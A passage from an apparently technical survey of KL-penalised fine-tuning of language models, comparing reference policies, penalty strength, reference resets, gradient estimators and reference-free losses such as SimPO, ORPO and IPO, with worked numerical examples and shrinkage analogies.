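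Zhao and colleagues suggest that their result fits the small amounts of data that language models need for fine-tuning. The connection is loose because their algorithm, unlike standard fine-tuning, adds a bonus to the estimated reward of uncertain responses so that the policy will try them. Pretraining is another obvious reason a language model would need few examples.

Such a bonus would be harmful with a fixed dataset, because the policy's guesses can't be tested. *On the Optimal Sample Complexity of Offline Multi-Armed Bandits with KL Regularization* (Ji, Di and colleagues, 2026) analyses a method that instead subtracts an allowance for uncertainty from each estimated reward. The allowance is proportional to one over the square root of the number of times the response appeared. The method then applies the usual formula for the best KL-penalised policy. A response that never appeared gets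 an estimate of 0 minus an allowance of 1, so neither of the unseen rare responses in the four-response example would get a high estimate.

With $S$ prompts, $A$ possible responses and a largest probability ratio of $C$ for the best penalised policy, Ji and colleagues show that the shortfall on the penalised objective is about

$$\min\left(\frac{SAC}{\beta n},\ \sqrt{\frac{SAC}{n}}\right),$$

apart from constants and logarithms, and that no method can improve on this in the worst case. Take $SAC=8$ and $n=800$. The shortfall is about 0.01 at $\beta=1$ and 0.1 at $\beta=0.1$, and weakening the penalty further leaves it at 0.1. The fast rate therefore applies only when the penalty is strong enough for the amount of data.

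Ji and colleagues also list an earlier result for a method with a KL penalty but no allowance for uncertainty. The method's error still falls as $1/n$, but it is multiplied by $e^{1/\beta}$, which is 2.7 at $\beta=1$ and 22,000 at $\beta=0.1$. The same exponential caused the problem in the four-response example. A method can therefore omit the allowance for uncertainty with only a modest increase in error if its KL penalty is strong, but not if the penalty is weak.

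Fast rates also hold beyond this setting. Zhao, Ji and colleagues (2026) prove one for the forward KL penalty in *Fast Rates for Offline Contextual Bandits with Forward-KL Regularization under Single-Policy Concentrability*, and again the slower rate returns when the penalty is weak. *Fast Rates for Offline Q-Learning with KL Regularization* (2026) gives a fast rate for sequences of decisions. It defines coverage by comparing the best penalised policy with the policy that generated the data, and measures success by the penalised return.

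A guarantee on the penalised objective does imply one on true reward, but the advantage in speed disappears. For any policy $\mu$, the loss of true reward relative to $\mu$ is at most the shortfall on the penalised objective plus $\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\mu\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})$. If the shortfall is $K/(\beta n)$ and $K$ does not depend on $\beta$, the total is

$$\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\mu\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})+\frac{K}{\beta n}.$$

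As in the theorem for $\chi$PO, one term increases with $\beta$ and the other decreases. The best $\beta$ is proportional to $1/\sqrt n$, and the total then also falls as $1/\sqrt n$. In practice $K$ does depend on $\beta$, because a weaker penalty lets the best penalised policy move further from the data.

### Generalisation when the reward model's data no longer match the policy

Tang, Chen and He (2026), in *Generalisation of RLHF under Reward Shift and Clipped KL Regularisation*, ask how far a developer can trust the score that a trained policy appears to achieve. The developer computes the penalised objective with a learned reward model, on $n$ prompts with $K$ sampled responses each. Programs often clip the log-ratio in the penalty to lie between $-\tau$ and $\tau$, because a few extreme values can make training unstable. The quantity of interest is the exact penalised objective with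 the true reward. For a policy fixed in advance, and if the prompts come from the same distribution as the reward model's data, the gap between the two is, with probability $1-\delta$, at most

$$(1+2\beta\tau)\Big(1+\frac{1}{\sqrt K}\Big)\sqrt{\frac{\log(4/\delta)}{2n}}+\sqrt{C^\pi}\,\epsilon_r+\beta\,\mathbb{E}\big[\text{amount clipped}\big],$$

where $\epsilon_r$ is the reward model's root-mean-square error on its own training distribution.

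With 10,000 prompts, four responses to each, $\beta=0.1$, $\tau=5$ and 95% confidence, the sampling part is 0.044. Suppose rewards lie between 0 and 1 and $\epsilon_r$ is 0.05. The reward part is then 0.06 for a policy with a coverage coefficient of 1.56. For the policy that gives a one-in-a-million response 5% of the time, it is 2.5, which is more than the range of the reward. More prompts or responses would not reduce the reward part, which falls only if the reward model improves or the developer collects comparisons closer to what the policy now writes.

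Clipping also trades bias against variance. A low threshold reduces sampling noise but changes the objective in a way that more data does not remove. Tang and colleagues find that the threshold with the lowest bound clips a smaller fraction of responses as the sample grows. The fraction is about 4.4% in this example and would be 0.44% with a hundred times as many prompts.

The bound measures how accurate the score is, so a bad policy can satisfy it easily. The reference policy has a coverage coefficient of 1 and no log-ratios to clip, so its score is about as reliable as possible, whether or not its responses are good. The bound also doesn't show that a stronger penalty helps. Raising $\beta$ directly increases the sampling and clipping parts, and it can tighten the bound only indirectly, by keeping the trained policy's coverage coefficient low.

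Even then, the penalty addresses only some of the mismatch. Tang and colleagues let the policy's prompts differ from those in the reward model's data, and they bound the square root of the full coverage coefficient by the product of a prompt factor and a response factor. Staying close to the reference policy reduces the response factor, but if users ask about subjects the labellers never saw, the prompt factor is large for every policy, including the reference.

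## Choosing the reference and the strength of the pull

Every shrinkage method needs a target and an amount of shrinkage. The James–Stein estimator computes the amount from the data. In fine-tuning, developers choose both the target (the reference policy) and the amount (set by $\beta$), and they usually find $\beta$ by trial and error.

A bad reference is also harder to outweigh than a bad target in ridge regression. Ridge gives the target less weight as data accumulate, so the effect of errors in the target fades. The log-odds of the best KL-penalised policy equal the reference policy's log-odds plus the estimated reward difference divided by $\beta$, so an error in the reference's log-odds carries over in full. Suppose the reference gives B with probability 0.02, where a good reference would give it with probability 0.2, and B's reward is one point higher than A's. With $\beta=1$, the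 trained policy gives B 5% of the time instead of 40%. Lowering $\beta$ to 0.1 raises B above 99% under either reference, but it also makes the effect of every reward error on the log-odds ten times as large.

### Setting $\beta$

In *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2026) ran a typical search for $\beta$, trying six values from 0.03 to 0.08 to train a one-billion-parameter Pythia model to summarise Reddit posts. Statisticians often choose ridge penalties similarly, by cross-validation.

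A developer choosing $\beta$ needs a measure of quality other than the proxy reward. Lowering $\beta$ never lowers the proxy reward of the best penalised policy, so a developer judging by the proxy reward would always pick the weakest penalty on the list. Ackermann and colleagues used a larger reward model in place of human judgement, both to label the training comparisons and to score the final summaries. A developer who relies on real people would have to collect new judgements for each value of $\beta$.

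Ziegler and colleagues, in some of their GPT-2 experiments, chose a target for the divergence and let a simple controller find $\beta$. After each batch they updated it by

$$\beta_{t+1}=\beta_t(1+0.1\,e_t),\qquad e_t=\frac{\text{measured KL}-\text{target KL}}{\text{target KL}},$$

with $e_t$ clipped to lie between −0.2 and 0.2, so that $\beta$ changed by at most 2% at a time. This removes the dependence on the units of the reward. If every reward doubles, $\beta$ doubles too and the policy ends up in the same place.

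The controller strengthens the pull when the estimated rewards favour a large move, whereas James–Stein shrinkage weakens when the measurements are far from the target. With starting probabilities of 0.8 for A and 0.2 for B and a KL budget of 0.109, the controller settles at $\beta=1$ if B's estimated lead is one point and at $\beta=3$ if the lead is three points. B's final probability is 0.405 in both cases. Strengthening the pull may be wise if large estimated leads are mostly errors, but the controller doesn't test whether they are.

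For the chi-squared penalty, the best strength $\beta$ is $\varepsilon/\sqrt{C^\mu}$, where $\varepsilon$ is the reward model's typical error and $C^\mu$ is the coverage of the policy to be matched, so choosing $\beta$ requires knowing that coverage. Huang and colleagues prove that, for policies derived from a set of reward functions, a single value of $\beta$ gives the best guarantee against every such policy, but they know of no way to find that value from data.

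Their fallback is to set $\beta=\varepsilon$, which doesn't depend on coverage. With $\varepsilon=0.01$, this raises the error bound only from 0.06 to 0.07 when the coverage coefficient is 4, but from 0.3 to 1.11 when it is 100. A bound of 1.11 is useless if rewards lie between 0 and 1. The fallback adapts to the amount of data, since four times as many comparisons halve $\beta$, but it doesn't use what the comparisons show about the reference.

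### Penalising only where the reward is uncertain

Ridge regression pulls estimates strongly in directions where the data are uninformative and weakly elsewhere. He, Ye and colleagues (2025) tried something similar with a KL penalty in *GARDO*. They worked with image generators, mainly Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, so their results may not carry over to language models.

An image's uncertainty score was the share of the other images in its batch that it beat on the proxy reward, minus the average share that it beat under two other reward models. For example, an image that beat 95% of the others on the proxy but averaged 40% under the other two models would score 0.55. The KL penalty applied only to the roughly 10% of images with the highest scores. Training did not maximise the two extra rewards, which were used only to identify suspicious images.

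He et al. also replaced the reference with the current policy whenever the divergence passed a threshold or after a set number of steps. Ziegler's controller would instead raise $\beta$ when the divergence was large, which pulls the policy back toward the reference.

The table compares a fixed penalty on all images with the gated penalty and moving reference. The two tasks were rendering legible text and placing the right objects in a scene. HPSv3 is a model of human preferences that was not used in training.

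| Task | Method | Proxy reward | HPSv3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text | Original model | 0.58 | 9.70 |
| Text | Fixed penalty, $\beta=0.01$ | 0.86 | 9.89 |
| Text | Gated penalty, $\beta=0.04$ | 0.91 | 9.22 |
| Scenes | Original model | 0.63 | 9.70 |
| Scenes | Fixed penalty, $\beta=0.01$ | 0.81 | 10.17 |
| Scenes | Gated penalty, $\beta=0.04$ | 0.95 | 8.61 |

In the same number of steps, the gated version reached a higher proxy reward, close to that of training with no penalty, but it scored below both the fixed penalty and the original model on HPSv3. The full method, which adds a bonus for unusual images, scored higher on HPSv3, at 9.75 for text and 9.27 for scenes, but still below the fixed penalty. The gate can't detect an error that all three reward models share.

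A counting task from He and colleagues shows more clearly how a poor reference can hold training back. They trained the model on prompts for one to nine objects and then tested it on prompts for ten, which the original model got right 1% of the time. Accuracy was 9% with a fixed penalty of 0.04, 27% with 0.01 and 38% with the full method. These experiments changed the gate and the reference together, so we can't tell from them how much each contributed.

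### Several references at once

A developer with several good models could penalise distance from all of them. *Theoretical Analysis of KL-regularized RLHF with Multiple Reference Models* proves that, for reverse KL, this is the same as using a single combined reference. If the weights $\alpha_i$ add up to 1,

$$\sum_i \alpha_i\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_i)=\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\bar\pi)+\text{constant},$$

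where $\bar\pi$ is the normalised weighted geometric mean of the references and the constant does not depend on $\pi$. Adding references therefore creates no new kind of pull. It helps only if $\bar\pi$ is a better target than the individual models.

Taking the geometric mean of the reference models' probabilities averages their log-odds. If two references have independent errors of equal size, weighting them equally halves the variance of the error compared with using one reference, just as averaging two measurements would. Models trained on much the same web text probably share many of their errors, so the real gain would be smaller.

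Under reverse KL, the combination gives zero probability to any response that at least one reference never gives, while the forward-KL combination keeps every response that at least one reference gives. An earlier approximation for reverse KL, which the paper credits to Le and colleagues, used the harmonic mean and was more restrictive than the exact solution. Suppose there are two possible responses, and two equally weighted references give the first one probabilities of 0.5 and 0.01. The approximation gives that response a probability of 0.03, compared with 0.09 under the exact solution.

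The paper is purely theoretical and takes the weights as given. A statistician would want to estimate them, giving more weight to references with smaller errors.

### References with too little spread

A reference can also be a bad target because it is too confident. *On Pathologies in KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning from Expert Demonstrations* (Rudner, Lu and colleagues, 2022) studied this in simulated walking robots and a simulated robotic hand. The reference was a neural network that imitated expert demonstrations. For each situation, it produced a normal distribution over actions with mean $\mu_0$ and variance $\sigma_0^2$. In situations unlike the demonstrations, the variance fell almost to zero, so the network was most confident where it had no data.

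If the trained policy's action has mean $\mu$ and variance $\sigma^2$, the KL divergence is

$$\log\frac{\sigma_0}{\sigma}+\frac{\sigma^2+(\mu-\mu_0)^2}{2\sigma_0^2}-\frac12.$$

Suppose the means of the policy and the reference differ by 0.5 and the policy's variance is 0.01. The divergence is 12.5 if the reference's variance is also 0.01, and 128 if it is 0.001. The slope of the penalty with respect to the action also grows in proportion to $1/\sigma_0^2$, so the policy updates become very large when the reference's variance $\sigma_0^2$ is small.

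Rudner and colleagues fixed the reference's mean actions at a level that achieved 60% of the best performance and varied only the variance, from 0.01 down to 0.001. As the variance fell, the penalty and the gradients exploded, and the policy learned more slowly or collapsed. Even smaller variances caused numerical overflow.

Setting a minimum variance did not solve the problem, because the reference still pulled hard toward poor actions in unfamiliar situations. One experiment, in which the hand had to open a door, compared references with identical mean actions but different ways of estimating the variance. When the variance came from neural networks, all with a floor of about 0.01, the trained policy succeeded at most 20% of the time. When it came from a Gaussian process, a statistical model whose variance grows away from its data, the policy succeeded nearly 100% of the time.

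The penalty grows more slowly for language models, which choose among discrete tokens. Raising a response to a probability of one half produces a divergence of about 2.8 if the reference gives it one time in a thousand, and 9.7 if the reference gives it one time in a billion. An overconfident reference would therefore increase the penalty for a correction without necessarily making training unstable. The other part of the result may apply better to language models. If supervised fine-tuning on a narrow dataset leaves a model confident about prompts unlike any in that dataset, a KL penalty will hold the model to those answers as strongly as to the well-founded ones.

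### Resetting the reference

Instead of finding a better reference before training, a developer can replace it during training with the current policy. Suppose each round reaches the best penalised policy and the reward model stays the same. The first round gives $\pi_1\propto\pi_{\text{ref}}\,e^{r/\beta}$. The second uses $\pi_1$ as its reference and gives

$$\pi_2\propto\pi_1\,e^{r/\beta}\propto\pi_{\text{ref}}\,e^{2r/\beta}.$$

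After $k$ rounds the policy is proportional to $\pi_{\text{ref}}\,e^{kr/\beta}$, which is the optimum of a single round with strength $\beta/k$, so with enough resets the pull toward the original model disappears. In the example with A and B, three rounds at $\beta=1$ raise B's probability from 0.2 to 0.405, then 0.649, then 0.834. One round at $\beta=1/3$ also gives 0.834.

Ackermann and colleagues found that resets worked better than a smaller $\beta$, although on this reasoning resets should offer no advantage. They trained the one-billion-parameter Pythia model with $\beta=0.3$ and a reset every 200 steps, and compared it with a run that kept the original reference and used $\beta=0.06$. The two optima should match after five rounds. After 1,200 steps the proxy rewards were similar, but the true reward, as measured by the larger reward model, was much higher with resets.

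The table shows the percentage of each trained model's summaries that beat the ones in the dataset. The first two columns are for GRPO, with $\beta$ tuned separately for each.

| Model | GRPO, fixed reference | GRPO, resets | DPO, fixed reference | DPO, resets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 1B | 62.2 | 78.1 | 45.9 | 45.5 |
| Pythia 2.8B | 68.5 | 76.4 | 68.0 | 66.6 |
| Qwen2.5 0.5B | 54.1 | 70.2 | 48.5 | 49.7 |
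| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 82.5 | 82.0 | 71.6 | 73.4 |

Ackermann and colleagues attribute the benefit to how training proceeds within each round. At the start of a round, the reward rises quickly and the gradients are large. Once the reward levels off, the gradients shrink and the policy settles into a flatter region, where small random changes to the weights reduce the reward only slightly. They also found that as the gradients shrank, the reward model got better at predicting preferences between the policy's own responses. The next round then starts from a policy whose responses the reward model scores more accurately.

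They support this with a proof that at a flat maximum, similar responses rarely get very different scores. If true quality changes gradually from one response to a similar one, a sudden jump in the score must be an error, and a flat maximum makes such errors less likely. The proof assumes that responses are points in a continuous space and that the policy is Gaussian, neither of which is true of text. A reward model can also be flat and wrong. (Their main proposal is to drop the KL penalty and penalise large gradients directly.)

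They also tested a simpler method that kept the original reference and lowered $\beta$ to $\beta/i$ in round $i$. This has the same sequence of optima as resetting. It did better than a constant $\beta$ but worse than resetting, and they suggest that only resetting holds the policy near the good region found in the previous round. Longer rounds generally helped too, but took more compute.

The advantage of resets was much less clear on AlpacaFarm, a dataset of general instructions, with GPT-4.1 Nano as the judge. With a 0.5-billion-parameter model, resets had a win rate of 17.4% and a tuned fixed penalty had 16.9%. The rates were 27.1% and 27.6% at 1.5 billion parameters, and 49.2% and 52.8% at 3 billion. For the middle size, Ackermann and colleagues ran the whole process three times, including supervised fine-tuning, sampling comparisons and training the reward model. Resets had win rates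 of 22.3%, 27.1% and 42.4%, and the fixed penalty had 25.1%, 27.6% and 38.5%. The rates varied far more between repetitions than between methods. Three repetitions are too few to estimate this variance well, but it is closer to what statisticians mean by the variance of an estimator than is the variance between random seeds on fixed data.

The DPO columns also show the effect of a stronger reference, because each reset replaces the original reference with a partly trained policy, which is normally better. Resets lowered the win rate for both Pythia models and raised it for both Qwen models, in each case by less than two points. Ackermann and colleagues speculate that DPO gains little from resets because it has no separate reward model with sharp peaks to avoid. None of these runs used a reference weaker than the starting model, or one taken from a larger model.

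### The strength that training actually applies

The penalty's actual strength may differ from the $\beta$ in the configuration file because of the gradient errors that Tang and Munos identified. A program can subtract an estimate of the penalty from the reward as a fixed number, or add the estimate to the loss and differentiate it. *Rethinking KL Regularization in RLHF* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) compares these options by the coefficient each puts on the gradient of a sampled response's log-probability. A positive coefficient means the penalty pushes the response's probability down.

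| Response's probability relative to the reference | Correct reverse KL | Three-term estimate in the loss | Log-ratio in the loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/100 | −4.61 | −99 | 1 |
| 1/2 | −0.69 | −1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 2 | 0.69 | 0.5 | 1 |
| 100 | 4.61 | 0.99 | 1 |

The penalty's pull on a sampled response should be proportional to $\log(\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}})$, and subtracting the log-ratio from the reward achieves this. Putting the three-term estimate in the loss, as GRPO does, makes the pull proportional to $1-\pi_{\text{ref}}/\pi$ instead. If a response has become 100 times as likely as under the reference, the pull is only about a fifth of what it should be, so a nominal $\beta$ of 0.1 acts on that response roughly like 0.02. If a response has become 100 times less likely, the pull is 21 times too strong, which can produce very large updates.

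If the plain log-ratio is put in the loss, its gradient weights every response equally, so the term adds noise without pulling the model toward the reference. In a small experiment with a 1.5-billion-parameter mathematics model and $\beta=0.5$, Liu and colleagues found that training with this term was almost indistinguishable from training with no penalty. They recommend half the squared log-ratio if the penalty has to go in the loss. Its gradient is the log-ratio times the gradient of the log-probability, which is correct when the responses come from the current policy. At the same $\beta$, the squared form kept the model closer to the reference than the three-term estimate did.

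Subtracting the three-term estimate from the reward has a stranger effect. The true gradient of reverse KL is the sum of what the estimate contributes through the loss and through the reward. For a single choice between responses, the loss part is the gradient of the forward KL, so the reward part must be the gradient of

$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})-\mathrm{KL}(\pi_{\text{ref}}\,\|\,\pi).$$

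Near the reference, the two divergences nearly cancel, so the penalty exerts almost no pull. Farther away, it can reward the policy for dropping responses. In the example with A and B, the penalty is 0.223 − 0.193 = 0.030 for the even split and minus infinity for a policy that never gives B.

*A Comedy of Estimators* tests each arrangement by training Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on mathematics problems at four values of $\beta$ from 0.05 to 1. With the three-term estimate in the reward, training collapsed partly or completely at every value. With the log-ratio in the loss, training was unstable for Llama at three of the four values and in some of the Qwen runs. Training was stable with the log-ratio in the reward and with the three-term estimate in the loss.

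Of the two stable arrangements, the one with the correct gradient did better. For Qwen with $\beta=0.05$, its accuracy was on average 6% higher in relative terms on two sets of mathematics problems and 19% higher on college physics, chemistry and biology questions, which were unlike the training data. For Llama, the gains were 16% on mathematics and 4% on the science questions. The correct gradient therefore helped on both familiar and unfamiliar tasks, but the gain was not consistently larger on the unfamiliar ones. Some of the gain may come from the strength of the penalty rather than its direction, because accuracy fell as $\beta$ rose and the two arrangements pull with different strengths at the same nominal $\beta$.

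The same problem complicates the experiments on resets. Ackermann and colleagues put the standard estimate from the TRL library in the loss. For GRPO, this is the three-term estimate, whose gradient is closer to that of forward KL. But the rule that $k$ rounds at $\beta$ match one round at $\beta/k$ holds only for reverse KL. In the example with A and B, three rounds of a forward penalty at $\beta=1$ give B a probability of 82%, while one round at $\beta=1/3$ gives it 75%. The runs with and without resets may therefore have been approaching different policies, which could account for part of the difference in true reward.

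## Training without a reference model

Setting $\beta$ to zero, or choosing a loss without $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, removes the pull toward the reference policy. The model still starts training from the same weights, and other features of training limit how far it moves from them. Whether a developer can omit the penalty depends on how well those features limit the movement.

### SimPO and ORPO

SimPO, short for simple preference optimisation, trains on pairs of preferred and rejected responses, as DPO does. Meng, Xia and Chen (2024), in *SimPO*, use the loss

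$$-\log\sigma\left(\frac{\beta}{|y_w|}\log\pi(y_w\mid x)-\frac{\beta}{|y_l|}\log\pi(y_l\mid x)-\gamma\right),$$

where $|y|$ is the number of tokens in a response. Each response's score is its average log-probability per token times $\beta$, and the margin $\gamma$ is the lead that the preferred response should have. Here $\beta$ sets the scale of the scores and does not multiply a distance from any reference. Typical values are 2 to 2.5 for $\beta$ and 0.5 to 1.5 for $\gamma$.

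*The Alignment Paradox* (2026) points out that this loss keeps strongly favoring a wider gap until the preferred response's average log-probability exceeds the rejected one's by more than $\gamma/\beta$. With $\beta=2$ and $\gamma=1$, that threshold is 0.5 per token. At the threshold, the gradient still has half its maximum weight, even though a 100-token preferred response is already about $5\times10^{21}$ times as probable as a rejected one of the same length.

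Meng and colleagues object to the reference model because it plays no part in generation. DPO can rank a pair correctly relative to the reference while leaving the preferred response less probable than the rejected one. This happened with almost half the training pairs that DPO ranked correctly. Dropping the reference also cut training time by about 20% and peak memory by about 10%, although a DPO program that runs the reference model separately can match the memory saving.

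ORPO (odds ratio preference optimisation) merges preference training with supervised fine-tuning. Hong, Lee and Thorne (2024), in *ORPO*, noticed that when they fine-tuned a model only on preferred responses, the rejected ones became more probable too. Their loss adds a term to counter this:

$$-\log p(y_w)-\lambda\log\sigma\left(\log\frac{p(y_w)}{1-p(y_w)}-\log\frac{p(y_l)}{1-p(y_l)}\right),\qquad p(y)=\pi(y\mid x)^{1/|y|}.$$

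Here $p(y)$ is the geometric mean of the response's token probabilities. If this mean is 0.5 for the preferred response and 0.4 for the rejected one, the odds are 1 and 0.67, and the odds-ratio term is 0.51 before it is multiplied by $\lambda$. Hong and colleagues set $\lambda$ between 0.1 and 0.25 for their larger models. *RainbowPO* (2024) shows that a length-normalised loss much like SimPO's is an upper bound on the odds-ratio term.

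ORPO needs no separate supervised stage, keeps only one model in memory, and halves the number of forward passes per batch. Its supervised term is a kind of anchor, but it pulls the model toward the preferred responses in the dataset, regardless of what the starting model would have written. Huang and colleagues prove that DPO with an added supervised term still fails on their four-response example, so such a term is not a reliable substitute for pessimism.

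Meng and colleagues compared these losses with DPO and with CPO, which removes the reference model from DPO's loss and adds a supervised term. The table gives the percentage of the 805 AlpacaEval 2 prompts on which a GPT-4 Turbo judge preferred the trained model's response to GPT-4 Turbo's, adjusted for response length.

| Method | Reference in the loss | Mistral 7B, base | Mistral 7B, instruct | Llama 3 8B, base | Llama 3 8B, instruct |
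|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | Yes | 15.1 | 26.8 | 18.2 | 40.3 |
| CPO | No | 9.8 | 23.8 | 10.8 | 28.9 |
| ORPO | No | 14.7 | 24.5 | 12.2 | 28.5 |
| SimPO | No | 21.5 | 32.1 | 22.0 | 44.7 |

SimPO did best, but the other two losses without a reference did worse than DPO on every model, so removing the reference can't explain why SimPO did better. When Meng and colleagues removed the length normalisation, SimPO's score fell to 11.9 on the Mistral base model and 19.1 on the instruct model, both below DPO's, and the model wrote long, repetitive text.

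In DPO, the reference model also reduces the effect of response length on the loss. A 200-token response has a much lower total log-probability than a 100-token response of similar quality, so when people prefer the longer one, a loss based on raw totals has to raise its probability enormously. Subtracting the reference's log-probability removes most of this difference, because the reference also gives long responses low totals. A loss without a reference has to correct for length in some other way.

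### Reinforcement learning with β = 0

In reinforcement learning, a developer who sets the penalty weight $\beta$ to zero no longer has to store or run the reference model. When rewards are checkable, the main reason to drop the penalty is that it can prevent large improvements. Suppose a correct answer earns a reward of 1 and a wrong one 0, and $\beta=0.1$. If the starting model solves a problem one time in a thousand, the best penalised policy solves it 96% of the time. If the starting model solves it one time in a million, the best penalised policy solves it only 2% of the time.

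A checker also stays about as accurate when the policy changes, whereas a reward model may become less accurate. Lambert's 2026 lecture, *Regularization in RL, Why RL Generalizes, and Why SFT Forgets*, gives this as the reason the penalty is playing a smaller role. Checkers do make mistakes, so the difference is one of degree.

Among the 2025 and 2026 recipes described earlier, Olmo 3, GLM-5, the Kimi models and TMax (the terminal-agent recipe from Lambert's team) dropped the penalty from reasoning or agent training, while DeepSeek-V3.2 kept it. Smaller projects often keep it too. Open-instruct, the training code behind the Olmo models, currently defaults to $\beta=0.05$, so developers train with a penalty unless they change that setting. *Beyond Binary Rewards* (2026), which trains models to unlearn particular knowledge, keeps a penalty for moving away from the model that contains the knowledge.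 This makes sense for unlearning, which aims to change one thing and leave the rest alone.

*Training LLMs for Multi-Agent Collaboration with Verifiable Information Rewards* (2026) applies the penalty only to sampled tokens whose advantage is exactly zero, where the reward pushes the token's probability neither up nor down. This resembles ridge regression, which shrinks coefficients most in the directions where the data are uninformative. The method also trains the model to imitate the original model's answers to about 2,500 general prompts per round. This directly affects how the model answers prompts outside reinforcement learning, which an ordinary penalty does not cover.

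### When no reference means a uniform reference

If the reference gives two responses the same probability, it cancels out of DPO's loss, leaving

$$-\log\sigma\big(\beta\log\pi(y_w)-\beta\log\pi(y_l)\big).$$

Leaving out the reference is therefore the same as using a uniform one. *Failure Modes of Maximum Entropy RLHF* (Çağatan and Akgün, 2025) derives the same loss from an objective that adds an entropy bonus to the expected reward. The optimal policy for this objective is proportional to $e^{r/\alpha}$, where $\alpha$ is the weight of the bonus, and following the derivation of DPO gives the loss above with $\alpha$ in place of $\beta$. SimPO is this loss with length normalisation and a margin, neither of which follows from the derivation.

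Without a reference model, the estimate still shrinks toward a target, but that target is equal probabilities instead of the starting model. For example, in *Harness-Aware Distillation for Small Language Model Agents* (October 2026), Choi, Moon and colleagues train a small agent to imitate a large one. Both run inside a harness, which is software that tracks the agent's surroundings and reports on them. At each step the large model chooses one action with the harness's report and one without it, and a reference-free loss trains the small model to prefer the action chosen with the report.

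Suppose the report makes no difference, and the large model chooses action 1 with probability 0.9 and action 2 with probability 0.1 either way. The two choices match 82% of the time, and those pairs produce no gradient. In 9% of cases the loss treats action 1 as preferred, and in another 9% it treats action 2 as preferred. These cancel exactly when

$$\beta\log\pi(1)-\beta\log\pi(2)=0,$$

so the preference loss is lowest at 0.5 and 0.5, whatever the value of $\beta$. The comparisons contained no evidence against the original 0.9 and 0.1, but the loss erased them. If each log-probability is measured relative to a reference that gives 0.9 and 0.1, the loss is lowest at 0.9 and 0.1.

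The same thing happens when the comparisons do favour one side. If action 1 wins 60% of the mixed pairs and $\beta=1$, the loss without a reference gives it a probability of 0.6. The loss with the reference gives it 0.93, because it multiplies the reference model's odds of 9 to 1 by the odds of 1.5 to 1 from the comparisons.

A uniform target can be better than the reference model. In the earlier example, where the reference and the reward both included the same preference, the policy gave a response 88% of the time although people preferred it only 73% of the time. With a uniform target, the policy would give that response 73% of the time.

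The equivalence with a uniform reference is exact only for responses of equal length. A reference that picks each token at random from a vocabulary of 100,000 lowers a response's log-probability by 11.5 per token, and these reductions cancel only if both responses have the same number of tokens. The example also omits parts of Choi and colleagues' method, which trains the small model to imitate the large one's full responses and scales the preference term to have about half as much influence. Using the large model as a reference made the results worse. Choi and colleagues suggest that this is because the large model's probabilities are a questionable guide when they follow reasoning written by the small one.

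A uniform target covering every possible string of tokens would pull the model toward gibberish, since nearly all such strings are meaningless. Preference losses avoid this problem because they compare only responses in the dataset. The probability of every other string depends on the starting weights and on how the network generalises.

### When a reference in the loss does not hold the policy

DPO uses a reference model, but this does not guarantee that training will stop near it. For one pair of responses, let $h$ be how much training has raised the log-odds of the preferred response over the rejected one, relative to the reference. DPO's loss for the pair is $-\log\sigma(\beta h)$, which falls as $h$ rises and approaches zero only as $h$ goes to infinity. If the dataset contains only one comparison of the pair, the best fit therefore gives the rejected response a probability of zero for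 every positive $\beta$.

Gheshlaghi Azar, Rowland and colleagues, in *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences*, made this problem the motivation for a different loss. If people compare the same pair many times and prefer one response in a fraction $q$ of cases, DPO's best fit is

$$h=\frac1\beta\log\frac{q}{1-q}.$$

With $q=0.73$ and $\beta=1$, this is about 1. But if the true preference is 73% and the dataset contains only five comparisons, they are unanimous in 21% of draws, and $h$ is then positive or negative infinity. The estimator's variance is also infinite, so the reference has not reduced the variance as a shrinkage target should.

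The same data would cause fewer problems with a separate reward model. The reward model's scores could also grow without limit in principle, but in practice they stay finite, and the KL penalty then keeps the policy's log-odds finite. *Human Alignment of Large Language Models through Online Preference Optimisation* (2024) describes the reward model as an important source of regularisation that DPO removes.

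Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues' alternative, identity preference optimisation (IPO), replaces the reward in the penalised objective with the probability that people prefer the response to one drawn from a fixed policy. A probability can't exceed 1, while the log-odds that DPO uses can grow forever. The loss for each comparison becomes

$$\Big(h-\frac{1}{2\beta}\Big)^2,$$

which is lowest at $h=1/(2\beta)$. For repeated comparisons of one pair, the best fit is $h=(2q-1)/(2\beta)$. With $\beta=1$, four wins out of five give $h=0.3$ and five out of five give $h=0.5$, compared with 1.39 and infinity for DPO.

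IPO therefore limits the estimator's variance, but it doesn't account for the number of comparisons, so five wins out of five move the policy as far as 500 out of 500. With a catalytic prior, the estimate would move closer to the data as comparisons accumulated.

IPO also controls only the ratio between the probabilities of two responses, so both can become much less probable while the ratio stays at its target. *Preference as Reward, Maximum Preference Optimization with Importance Sampling* (2023) trained models on conversations about helpfulness and harmlessness, and found that DPO and IPO both caused significant declines on unrelated tests of common sense and mathematics. A method with an explicit penalty for moving away from the reference model preserved the scores. In Meng and colleagues' comparison, DPO scored between 3.3 and 6.5 points above IPO on the four models, despite its theoretical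 flaw.

That is probably because developers rarely train DPO to its optimum. They usually make only a few passes through the data, and $\beta$ influences how far the policy has moved when they stop. To reduce the loss on a pair to 0.01, $h$ has to reach 4.6 with $\beta=1$ and 46 with $\beta=0.1$.

DPO does collapse when $\beta$ is weak enough. *GAW-PO* (2026) tried seven values from 0.2 down to 0.002, and DPO lost almost all its performance at the lowest. The paper's own method reduces the weight of tokens in rejected responses when lowering their probability would also undo preferred behaviour. This method performed best at 0.002, where it beat DPO's best result at any setting. A policy can apparently move far from the reference without harm if the updates avoid undoing preferred behaviour.

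### What limits movement without a penalty

In regression, stopping gradient descent early acts much like ridge shrinkage toward the starting point. The earlier ridge example with $\lambda=1$ left 91% of the weight on the starting point in a direction with eigenvalue 0.1 and 1% in a direction with eigenvalue 100. Gradient descent on half the squared error, with 200 steps of size 0.005, leaves 90% in the first direction and almost none in the second.

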